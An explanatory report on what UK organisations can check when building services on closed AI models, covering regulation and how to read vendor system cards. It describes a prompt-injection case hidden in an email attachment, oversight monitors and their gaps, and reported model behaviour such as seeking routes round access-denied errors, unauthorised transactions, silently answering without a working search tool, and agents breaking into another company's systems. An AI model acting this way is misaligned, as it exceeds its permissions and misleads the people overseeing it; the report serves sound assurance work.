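# Assuring applications built on AI models that the deployer cannot inspect: what UK organisations can and cannot check

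## What is a closed-model application, and who can inspect which part of it?

A closed-model application is software that depends on an AI model that another company owns and runs. The organisation behind the application sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, but cannot inspect the model itself. Customer-service chatbots, drafting tools and document-search systems often work this way.

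The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces for any input. The vendor is the company that sets the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, and that serves the model to customers. Models such as GPT and Claude are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write code. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product or service on the model and is accountable for its use. The deployer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The application consists of the model and the instructions, documents, tools, filters, permissions and human checks that the deployer puts around it.

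A deployer makes most of the application but none of the model, which makes it difficult to show that the product deserves trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Developers, deployers and specialist third parties can all carry it out, but what they can establish depends on their access. White-box access lets them inspect a system's inner workings, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and observe outputs. Some assurers get only documents. A deployer has white-box access to its own instructions and tools and black-box access to a closed model, and for the rest it relies on what the vendor chooses to document. Hiring an outside assurer does not by itself solve this problem. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which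 runs UK policy on AI assurance, reported in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that limited access to information about new models was restricting the supply of third-party assurance.

A fictional housing-repairs assistant at a fictional English council illustrates the split. The assistant reads tenants' emails, searches the council's policy documents, drafts replies and can book a contractor. It handles 200,000 conversations a year, or about 550 a day, using a closed model that the council reaches by API. Most of this is ordinary. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found councils already using chatbots for service information and triage. Booking a contractor goes further, because a mistake there costs money.

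### One email, five layers

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of AI models sold as a service. It divides such a service into five layers, numbered from the vendor's end: (1) model supply, (2) inference runtime, (3) interface, (4) context assembly, and (5) output and use. A request starts in layer four.

Suppose a tenant emails the council on Monday to say that the boiler has been broken since Saturday and there is a baby in the flat. The council's software first assembles the context, which is the single text that the model will receive. It starts with the system prompt, the council's standing instructions ("answer repairs enquiries, never promise compensation"), followed by the tenant's email, two passages that a search tool has pulled from the repairs policy, and a description of the booking tool. The council can log every word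 of this, but it cannot ensure that the model ranks the council's instructions above the tenant's words, and both above anything in a retrieved document. Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces that ranking, because all three kinds of text arrive as tokens (the word fragments that models process) in one sequence.

The text now passes to layer three, the vendor's gateway, which checks the council's credentials, applies usage limits and content policies, and later returns the answer and bills for it by the token. Some vendors also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token. Zhou and colleagues call this layer the customer's "only window" into what the vendor served and charged for. Through it the vendor claims that a particular model ran and used a particular number of tokens, but gives the council no means to check this.

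Behind the gateway, in layer two, the vendor's serving software schedules the email with other customers' requests, runs them together on shared chips and reuses earlier computation when prompts begin the same way. The only effect the council notices is a faster or slower reply.

The computation uses the model's weights, which belong to layer one, as do the training data and the further training that taught the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A customer who pays for fine-tuning (extra training on its own examples) knows which examples it uploaded, but the vendor still runs the resulting model. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the vendor does not return that reasoning, the council sees only the answer.

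Layer five begins when the model returns its answer, which contains a draft reply to the tenant and a request to book an emergency heating engineer. The council can see both, and its software decides whether to send the reply and book the engineer.

Zhou and colleagues assign layers one to three to the vendor and layer four to the application's developer. The table applies their division to the invented council, assuming that it uses a public API and wrote its own software. The entries on what the council can see follow from that arrangement, though individual contracts may let it see a little more or less.

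| Layer | What happens there | Who controls it | What the council can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model supply | Training, alignment, any fine-tuning | Vendor | The vendor's published documents; fine-tuning examples the council uploaded | Weights, training data, the effect of training on behaviour |
| 2. Inference runtime | Shared machines run the model | Vendor | Response times | Batching, caching, serving configuration |
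| 3. Interface and metering | Access checks, content policies, answers, billing | Vendor | What it sent, what came back, the token count, sometimes log-probabilities | Which model really answered; any reasoning the vendor withholds |
| 4. Context assembly | Instructions, email, documents and tools become one text | Council | Everything, if it keeps logs | How the model weighs one part of the text against another |
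| 5. Output and use | Replies go out, tools act | Council, then tenants and contractors | Drafts, bookings, complaints | What people do with a reply once they have it |

Other arrangements change who can inspect each layer. In a private deployment, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. This gives the customer some oversight of layer two but does not show how the vendor trained the model. Buying through a reseller or gateway reduces what the council can check, because it has only the intermediary's word for which model receives its requests.

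Many deployers can also see less of layer four than the table's fourth row suggests. DSIT surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*, and 85% of those using AI used it for language tasks. Of the businesses using it for language tasks, 71% had bought external software or a ready-to-use system and 14% had developed something in-house, sometimes by adapting existing software. A business that buys a finished product may never see its system prompt or know which passages the search tool retrieved. Layer four then belongs to another supplier, and the business can directly inspect only layer five. Councils can end up in the same position without choosing to. Fenning warns that suppliers who add AI to products councils already own may in effect force it on them.

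### Hazards the council creates and hazards it inherits

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Some hazards arise in the application. The repairs assistant might quote an out-of-date policy that someone left in the folder it searches, and tell the family with the baby to expect an engineer in five days. It might put one tenant's address in a reply to another, because the council gave the assistant's account access to every file. It might book a £900 call-out that nobody approved, because the booking tool has no spending limit. In each case the council can find the cause in its own logs, fix it, and rerun the same email to check whether the fix worked.

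A model-level hazard is part of the model itself, so it is present in every application built on that model. One kind is a latent dangerous capability, something harmful that the model can do but does not show in ordinary use. For example, a model may be able to attack computer networks, but an email about a boiler is unlikely to reveal this. Another kind is misaligned behaviour, where the model pursues something other than what its developer and user intend, beyond simple error. For example, a model whose training rewarded closed cases might mark repairs as finished when the information it has suggests they are not. The council did not introduce either hazard, cannot see the weights that contain them, and cannot remove them by rewriting the system prompt.

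A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what would move with the model to a different customer. The hacking skill would, but the out-of-date policy would stay in the council's folder.

Many hazards involve both the model and the application around it. In prompt injection, for example, text inside an input makes the model follow instructions that its deployer never gave. A tenant's attachment might contain an instruction, in white type, for the assistant to book a certain firm at the emergency rate. The weakness is in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data, but the loss depends on a permission that the council granted. The council cannot fix the weakness, but it can require a member of staff to approve any booking above a set price. An injected instruction to make such a booking would then produce an unusual request for staff to review.

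A wrong statement of policy can also come from the model, which may misstate a passage even when the search tool retrieves the correct one. Replacing old documents would not fix that. Fenning lists hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) and bias among the weaknesses that make careful human supervision essential, but adds that supervision sometimes costs too much to be practical. If the model misstated policy in one conversation out of 10,000, the council would still send 20 wrong answers a year unless someone caught them.

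For hazards like these, the council can often measure how frequently the failure happens in its own setting and limit the damage. Why the model fails, and whether the next version will fail in the same way, depend on layer one.

### How common closed models are, and why deployers accept them

Official surveys do not measure what share of UK organisations rely on closed models. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used AI in June 2026, and that 18% used large language models, the kind behind the repairs assistant. Businesses most commonly got AI through free-to-use or purchased software. This suggests heavy use of closed models but does not prove it, because a purchased product can run on an open model without the buyer knowing. A Local Government Association survey found that councils used generative tools such as ChatGPT, a closed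 service, more than any other kind of AI, according to The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*. The share of councils using no AI had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year.

The nearest figure to a UK split between open and closed models comes from a poll commissioned by Meta, which has released open models of its own and has an interest in the answer. Public First's *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source ai* reported that a third of businesses had adopted an open-source AI tool, based on a poll of 541 senior decision-makers in November and December 2025. This doesn't give the share using closed models, because some of the other two thirds use no AI and businesses in the first third may use closed models too. The figure also depends on what "open source" means in AI, which OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) treats as unresolved. That report records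 a shift towards the narrower phrase "open weight", for models whose weights anyone can download.

International figures cannot fill the gap, partly because they change so quickly. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* used data in which closed models had roughly 80% of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers switch freely between models. By 2026, open-weight models had 69.1% of the volume classed as open or closed, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). These figures also reflect developers who can compare prices for each request, so they are a poor guide to what a council with a three-year contract uses.

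A lack of in-house skills explains more of the attraction of closed models than price does. MIT Sloan reports research by Nagle and Yue in which open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run. Businesses that bought ready-made systems told DSIT that they lacked the expertise to build their own, or that building would cost too much. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," said one small retailer. A car manufacturer told Public First that an external API provider does much of the work of keeping a system reliable for millions of users, which the deployer must do itself if it runs an open model. Hosting companies also rent out open models by API, so this is only part of the explanation. Habit and existing contracts probably account for some of the rest.

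Choosing an open model would also let the council inspect less than the name suggests. The council could keep one version fixed, run it on its own machines and pay specialists to examine its internals. But OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) points out that the training data, methodology and training code may all stay closed even when the weights are open. The council would then still have to ask the developer how the model was trained and on what data.

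## What must a UK deployer be able to show, and to whom?

The UK has chosen to regulate AI sector by sector, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes, and has no single AI law that divides responsibility between a vendor and its customers. A deployer therefore answers to whichever regulators already oversee its work. The council with the repairs assistant answers to the Information Commissioner for what it does with tenants' personal data. A hospital that buys an AI note-taker must also meet clinical safety standards, and a bank must satisfy the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. Many of these duties predate ChatGPT. They apply to what an organisation does with a system, so having bought it from someone else is rarely a defence.

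Parliament enacted some of these duties, while others are guidance that a deployer can ignore without breaking any law. Regulators keep revising the texts, so a deployer should check for a newer edition before citing one.

### Personal data

Under the UK GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The council decided to use tenants' emails to arrange repairs, so it is the controller. It must comply with the law and be able to show that it does. It may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees about protecting the data, and its contract with each one must entitle it to the information it needs to check that the processor is complying.

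Vendors' business terms usually describe the vendor as a processor, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not treat that label as decisive. In its December 2024 response to five consultations on generative AI, the ICO said that roles depend on who actually makes the decisions about each use of the data. A vendor that serves a closed model has already decided much of how the processing works, so the vendor and deployer may be joint controllers, who must agree openly which of them does what. This is the ICO's reading of the law, and a court could read it differently.

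The ICO also said that how accurate a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A model that helps a games designer invent storylines can make things up, but one that summarises customer complaints needs to be accurate. The council therefore needs evidence that its model is accurate on repairs emails, which a vendor's general benchmark score will not provide.

The main document is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which a controller must complete before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the March 2023 edition of its guidance on AI, the ICO expects most uses of AI that involve personal data to need one. The table applies the legal requirements for a DPIA to the repairs assistant.

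| What the assessment must cover | What the council can establish | What only the vendor knows |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the processing | Which parts of each email go to the API, and why | Where the vendor keeps copies, and which of its staff can read them |
| Whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Whether the assistant works without the tenant's full file | Whether the vendor reuses the emails for its own purposes |
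| The risks to people | How often test replies are wrong or reveal another tenant's details | Whether the model memorised personal data in training |
| The measures that reduce those risks | Whether its own filters, permissions and staff checks work | Whether the vendor's security works as described |

API access and decent logs are enough to fill the middle column. For the right-hand column the council depends on documents and contract terms.

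The ICO has already examined an assessment of this kind. In October 2023 it gave Snap, the company behind Snapchat, a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, a chatbot Snap had built on OpenAI's GPT technology. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks before launch, particularly those to children. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had produced a fuller assessment. The ICO pursued the deployer and accepted an assessment by a company that had not trained the model. That suggests a deployer can meet the duty without seeing the weights, although Snap probably had more bargaining power with its supplier than a council would.

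Breaches are harder to report when they happen on the vendor's servers, because the council's logs will show nothing unusual. The council can find out only from the vendor, which, as a processor, must by law tell the controller without undue delay. Once a controller becomes aware of a breach that puts people at risk, it has 72 hours to report it to the ICO.

### Security of a component the deployer did not build

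The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI comes closer than data protection law to addressing closed models directly. DSIT, which Mondaq reports no longer exists, published it in January 2025 as a voluntary code of 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of 2026. The standard is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

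The code sets separate duties for developers, who create or adapt a model or a system, and system operators, who put one into use. A council that wrote its own software around a bought-in model is arguably both. It would then have to carry out due diligence on any external component and assess its security risks, including those specific to AI. It would also have to rerun evaluations on a released model before using it. Through an API, the council can rerun tests of the model's behaviour, such as whether it obeys instructions hidden in an attachment, but not a vendor's tests of the model's internals.

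A separate provision allows an organisation to use a model that is not well documented or secured if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and puts mitigating controls in place. Having no other supplier can count as a justification. For the repairs assistant, the council's records might show that it compared three vendors, that none disclosed its training data, and that staff therefore approve every booking above £200.

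A deployer can do all of this without the vendor's help, which makes the provision practical but also weak. If every leading vendor withholds the same information, every customer can write the same justification, and no vendor comes under pressure to disclose more.

### Health: a safety case with a gap in the middle

Suppose a GP surgery buys an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A small company makes the scribe and sends each transcript to a vendor's closed model for summarising, so the surgery, the company and the vendor share responsibility for the note.

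NHS England's clinical risk standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, here the scribe company, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it, here the surgery. The current versions date from 2018 and are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each organisation needs a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, a hazard log, and a clinical safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The standards do not apply to the model vendor unless it markets its model as a health product.

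One entry in the surgery's hazard log might be that the scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of the note. A clinician can judge how serious that would be. The scribe company can estimate how likely it is by running recorded consultations through the product and counting omissions. The log also needs causes and controls. The company can rule out a faulty microphone or a badly written prompt, but if the model sometimes drops the allergy, nobody outside the model vendor can find out why. The surgery then has to rely on controls that work whatever the cause, such as having the doctor read the note before signing it.

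NHS England's guidance on ambient scribing, published in April 2025, applies these standards to scribes. A deploying organisation should complete its own DCB0160 safety case and a DPIA, and should obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents. The guidance also warns that the organisation may still be liable if the product causes harm. The guidance isn't law, although several of the documents it calls for are legally required. In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote to warn NHS organisations that non-compliant scribes were in wide use.

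The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 add further duties. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A tool that only transcribes speech probably falls outside this definition, but NHS England's guidance is that generative summarising is likely to fall within it. The manufacturer is the company that sells the product under its own name for a medical purpose, so the scribe company must hold the technical file and, under rules in force since June 2025, monitor the product more closely once it is on the market.

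Many medical device makers follow IEC 62304, an international software standard that uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for components like the closed model. A manufacturer may build on SOUP if it specifies what the component must do, records exactly which version it uses and, for higher-risk software, reviews the supplier's published list of known faults.

That works well for a database or an operating system. With a closed model, the scribe company has only the version the API reports, and cannot check it. A vendor may publish a system card, its own report on a model's tests, safeguards and known risks, but this is not a list of numbered faults that a manufacturer can work through. An API customer can therefore follow the SOUP procedure but get much less from it than its designers expected.

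The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the device rules, has accepted that they need rethinking for AI. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise it on a new framework.

### Finance: the rule that assumes the most

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, on model risk management, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and its definition of a model is wide enough to cover many uses of a language model. PRA supervisors judge banks against the statement, although it is not legislation.

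Under SS1/23, a bank that uses a vendor's model should satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the bank's own internal standard. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to its business, validate its own use of the model, and keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes.

A bank that uses a closed model to sort customer complaints by urgency can easily validate its own use of the model. Staff label a few thousand old complaints, and the bank compares the model's ranking with theirs and repeats this every month. The rest of the validation is much harder, because validators normally review a model's design, the data behind it and the assumptions its builders made. A supplier of a credit-scoring model can provide a development report that covers all of this. Vendors of closed general-purpose models do not normally give customers anything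 comparable, and a bank with only API access cannot reconstruct the information. This rule depends most clearly, of all those discussed here, on knowledge that only the vendor has.

SS1/23 lets a bank use a model it cannot fully validate by restricting the model's use, adding controls and recording an exception for senior managers to approve. In practice, that probably means using closed models for tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to spot, and not for lending decisions.

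In a 2024 survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), third-party products made up a third of AI uses. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. The regulators attributed the lack of complete understanding mainly to third-party models.

The critical third parties regime could give regulators some of the access that banks lack. Since January 2025 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have had rules for any supplier that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A designated supplier must test its resilience, report serious incidents and give its financial customers information about them. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance in January 2026, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee urged it to designate the major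 AI and cloud providers.

Designating a supplier would help with outages and cyber attacks. It would do less for the bank's validators, because the regime is about keeping services running and restoring them after disruption. A model can run without interruption and still rank complaints badly. Banks also keep their own responsibilities when a supplier is designated.

The FCA, which regulates how firms treat customers, has chosen to rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its AI Live Testing scheme, whose first participants it announced in December 2025, lets firms try out AI systems on real customers with support from the FCA and Advai, a specialist testing company. These trials produce evidence about the firm's application in its own market, which is the kind of evidence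 a deployer can gather through an API. The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers must obtain about AI if they are to be personally accountable for the harm it causes.

### Central government: guidance, and a public form to fill in

Departments work from guidance called the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. It has no statutory force. Its ten principles include meaningful human control, security and having the right skills. A department can follow nearly all of the playbook with only API access, because the principles concern how civil servants choose, use and supervise a tool.

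Records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard require more detail. A department publishes one for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The government made this compulsory for departments in February 2024 as a matter of policy, and later set out which other public bodies the requirement covers. Councils may publish records voluntarily.

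Some parts of the form are hard to complete for a service built on a closed model, such as GOV.UK Chat. This assistant answers questions using pages from the government's website, and the Government Digital Service ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a pilot in late 2024. The owners of such a service can easily complete the fields on its purpose, human oversight, risks and model name. The standard template also asks about the model's architecture and the data used to develop it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so for that field the owners can do little more than name the vendor and describe the web pages they added themselves. The public can therefore learn very little about the model even from a record with every field completed.

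Many tools had no record. The Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by January.

Defence and security bodies have gone further than most in checking what suppliers tell them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers. It found that the need to assess AI providers' claims helped drive demand for assurance, while information asymmetries limited its supply, much as DSIT had reported of the wider market.

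GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, handles this largely in-house. It built a repository called Bailo, where every model has a standard information card that goes through a technical review and then a policy review. The Ministry of Defence has set up a Model Arena, where suppliers compete by demonstrating their models on defence tasks. One official interviewed by Karner and colleagues wanted government to set the thresholds, contractors to test against them, and government to validate the results. A large department might persuade vendors to accept that, but a district council with one software contract almost certainly could not. Police forces, which have more at stake than most councils, told the researchers they worried about getting locked in to a handful of suppliers.

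### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

None of these regimes requires a vendor to tell an ordinary customer that its model has behaved dangerously elsewhere. Ministers have said they want to change part of this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the UK's 2018 rules on the security of essential services. The Bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

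The existing rules cover operators of essential services in healthcare, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the Bill would add medium and large managed service providers, data centres of 1 megawatt or more, and companies that remotely control very large electrical loads. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Managed service providers offer continuing services such as remote IT support. In a July debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that these providers have "deep access" to their customers' systems.

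The council is not on that list. The company that runs its IT might be, unless public authorities control it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in February that providers under public authority oversight already have to follow the Government cyber security strategy, according to the Hansard extract on Parallel Parliament (2026). The AI vendor's position is less clear. It might count as a cloud computing service, or a regulator might designate it as a critical supplier, but selling access to a model doesn't obviously put a company in either category.

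A regulated provider would have to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter, digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to identify the customers likely to have been adversely affected and tell them what happened. The duty would extend to serious security incidents that had not yet disrupted a service. If the vendor came within scope, it would have to tell the council if attackers broke into the servers that process tenants' emails, but not if the model merely began to misstate the repairs policy.

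The Bill had little to do with AI until the autumn of 2026. In July that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools.) On 12 October Narayan announced amendments on what he called "loss-of-control" risks. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying they would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses". In a written statement the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) argued that Britain could not leave it to AI developers alone to judge how dangerous their products are and keep them under control. Deployers face the same problem, but most of his remedies were for the state to carry out: government testing, better cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents.

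The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. It adds that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the new powers gave the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after the November debate in the Commons, thought the clause did too little, because it would let the government gather information only after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent had caused an incident, and reporting near misses would remain voluntary.

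If Miller is right about near misses, the clause is narrower than Narayan's October announcement suggested. Miller works for HelmGuard, an AI security firm, so he has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring. But he reports that when Dame Chi Onwurah MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Until ministers publish the secondary legislation, a deployer cannot know whether the clause will ever require anything of it.

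Suppose the repairs assistant, acting on a garbled email, tries to open the council's payroll system and the password stops it. On Miller's reading, nobody would have to report that, and the vendor would learn of it only if the council chose to tell them. The council itself would know only if it had logged what the assistant tried to do. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless organisations can see what their agents are doing while running.

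Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since gone further than the Bill. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he told the Commons Liaison Committee he wanted international agreement that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage the risks. UK deployers cannot yet rely on any of this. The Bill's most immediate effect on organisations outside its scope may come through the market. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, they can expect to feel it in procurement requirements, supply-chain obligations and insurance terms. As a buyer, the council can also write the Bill's 24-hour notice into its contract with the vendor, if the vendor agrees.

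## What can a deployer learn from the vendor's documents and contract?

The council's impact assessment had a column that only the vendor could fill in. The obvious place to look for the missing entries is the vendor's paperwork. API customers usually get plenty of it, but most of it has little to do with how the model behaves.

| Document | What it is evidence for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
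| System card | How the model behaved in the tests the vendor chose to report | How it behaves on repairs emails |
| Usage policy | What the vendor forbids, and when it may cut a customer off | Whether the model itself refuses those things |
| API documentation | What the interface accepts and returns, and which settings exist | Whether the model served is the one named |
| Security certificates and reports (ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2) | An outside auditor examined the company's security controls | Anything about the model's answers |
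| AI management certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | The company has procedures for managing AI risk | How well a particular model came through them |
| Data-processing terms | What the vendor has bound itself to do with tenants' data | Whether it does it |
| Service levels | How much downtime the vendor allows itself, and what it pays for more | Whether the answers are any good |

A vendor can meet a promise of 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, even if its model misquotes the repairs policy all month. Certificates don't cover the model's answers either, because the auditor examines the company's procedures and not the model. They are still worth having, because a vendor with poor security could leak tenants' emails however good its model was, and the council has no other way to check the vendor's data centre. Only the system card reports how the model behaves.

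### Reading one system card as the council would

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and fairly frank about bad results. OpenAI published it on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model. On 22 September it added an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another on dots, which are agents that run continuously and handle email and other work for their users. A council paying for 200,000 conversations a year might well want Sol or Luna, but the card contains much less information about them.

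The results closest to the repairs assistant's work come from simulated workplaces. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, messaging, browser and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted the unwanted outcomes. Every task could be completed safely. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3% when OpenAI added a confirmation policy (instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user). The policy did not reduce data leaks, which occurred at a rate of 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

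Those are probably the most useful numbers in the document for a council whose assistant can book a £900 call-out, but the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna does not include this test. The closest available figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, from the previous generation, whose rate of unauthorised transactions was 33.5% without the policy and 5.3% with it.

The card reports two results for prompt injection that look very different. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party content such as an attachment. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure is for a single attempt while Gray Swan's covers 15. Gray Swan's way of counting is more suitable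 here because a dishonest contractor can email the council every day.

In a smaller test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final answer fails to mention the problem. In the council's case, a failure would be a confident reply about repair deadlines from a model that had never seen the policy. Astra failed 1.6% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time. OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions that it adds in its own products to discourage such behaviour. The council's software would presumably lack those instructions too, so this test's conditions are close to the council's own.

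The card also reports that when Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls outside the model that might have stopped it. Even so, the council should assume that its assistant will sometimes look for another route when it is denied access, and should set the account's permissions accordingly.

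The section on factual errors is less helpful. Its one test uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Astra made fewer errors than its predecessor, but the test does not isolate the council's biggest worry, that the model will misstate a passage the search tool has correctly supplied.

Other results concern products the council would not be using. In the test most like the council's inbox, described in the appendix on dots, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails. Of these, 16,600 were attacks that tried to extract private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. But dots run inside their own software with their own confirmation policy, and the council would have neither if it only called Astra through the API. In another exercise, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's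 coding work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI regards this as better evidence about its internal use of the model than about anyone else's use.

One passage describes a monitor that could affect how the council writes its software. OpenAI uses it to check Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and it can pause a conversation. OpenAI applies the monitor to Astra in its newer Responses API but not in its Chat Completions API. Even in the Responses API, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause anything automatically if nothing links the council's requests to each other.

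OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the same card, states that monitoring covers all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment but omits these conditions. A procurement officer who read only the summary would get too favourable an impression. An officer considering Sol or Luna would also need the GPT-5.6 system card, because OpenAI refers readers to it for both models' safeguards.

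The council can't repeat most of these tests. The attacks came from a private attacking model, the simulated workplaces belong to OpenAI, and the research on whether monitors can catch Astra misbehaving relies on its raw reasoning, which customers do not receive. A few of the ideas are easy for anyone to copy, such as disconnecting a search tool and seeing what the assistant writes.

The card lacks some of the information the council needs. OpenAI says little in it about training data beyond that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The council cannot tell from this whether the model memorised anything about its tenants. OpenAI also does not promise in the card that the model it tested is the one that will answer a tenant next March. It notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so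 a model can evidently change while keeping its name.

### From the vendor's finding to the council's claim

Suppose the council wants to write in its risk assessment that the assistant will rarely book a contractor without permission, and cites OpenAI's 4.3%. That conclusion needs several assumptions that the card cannot supply:

- The model answering tenants is the version that OpenAI tested. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Luna made unauthorised transactions about five times as often as Astra, so a cheaper or older model could be much worse.
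- The same safeguards surround it. The confirmation policy alone prevented most of GPT-5.6 Luna's unauthorised transactions. A council that writes its own system prompt has to write its own version of that policy, and has no figure for how well its version works.
- The use is similar. OpenAI built its tasks to be difficult, whereas most repairs emails are dull. On the other hand, its simulated workers were not dealing with frightened tenants, garbled addresses and a contractor who gains from every emergency booking.
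- The vendor reported honestly and competently.

It is harder to tell which safeguards applied to a test result when one system card covers several products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A reader has to check which form produced each result, and even the vendor can mislabel them. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

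Vendors also make plainer mistakes. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training portion of a well-known reasoning test. It then corrected this to include the public test portion, though the scores it reported came from a separate set of questions. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing corrections, but a council that relies on a card should keep a dated copy and check for changes.

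Small changes to a test can affect results as much as errors do. In the main text of the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate with the broken search tool is about ten times Astra's. In the appendix on dots, which gives rates after what OpenAI calls slight updates to the test, the ratio is nearer 50. Astra fails less often in both versions, but the size of the gap deserves little weight.

The council also cannot multiply a vendor's rate by its own number of bookings to predict how many will be unauthorised. If the assistant made 10,000 bookings a year, a 4.3% rate would mean 430 unauthorised ones, but that estimate would be unreliable because OpenAI picked tasks likely to go wrong. The true figure might be 5, or 600 if the council's own instructions are poor.

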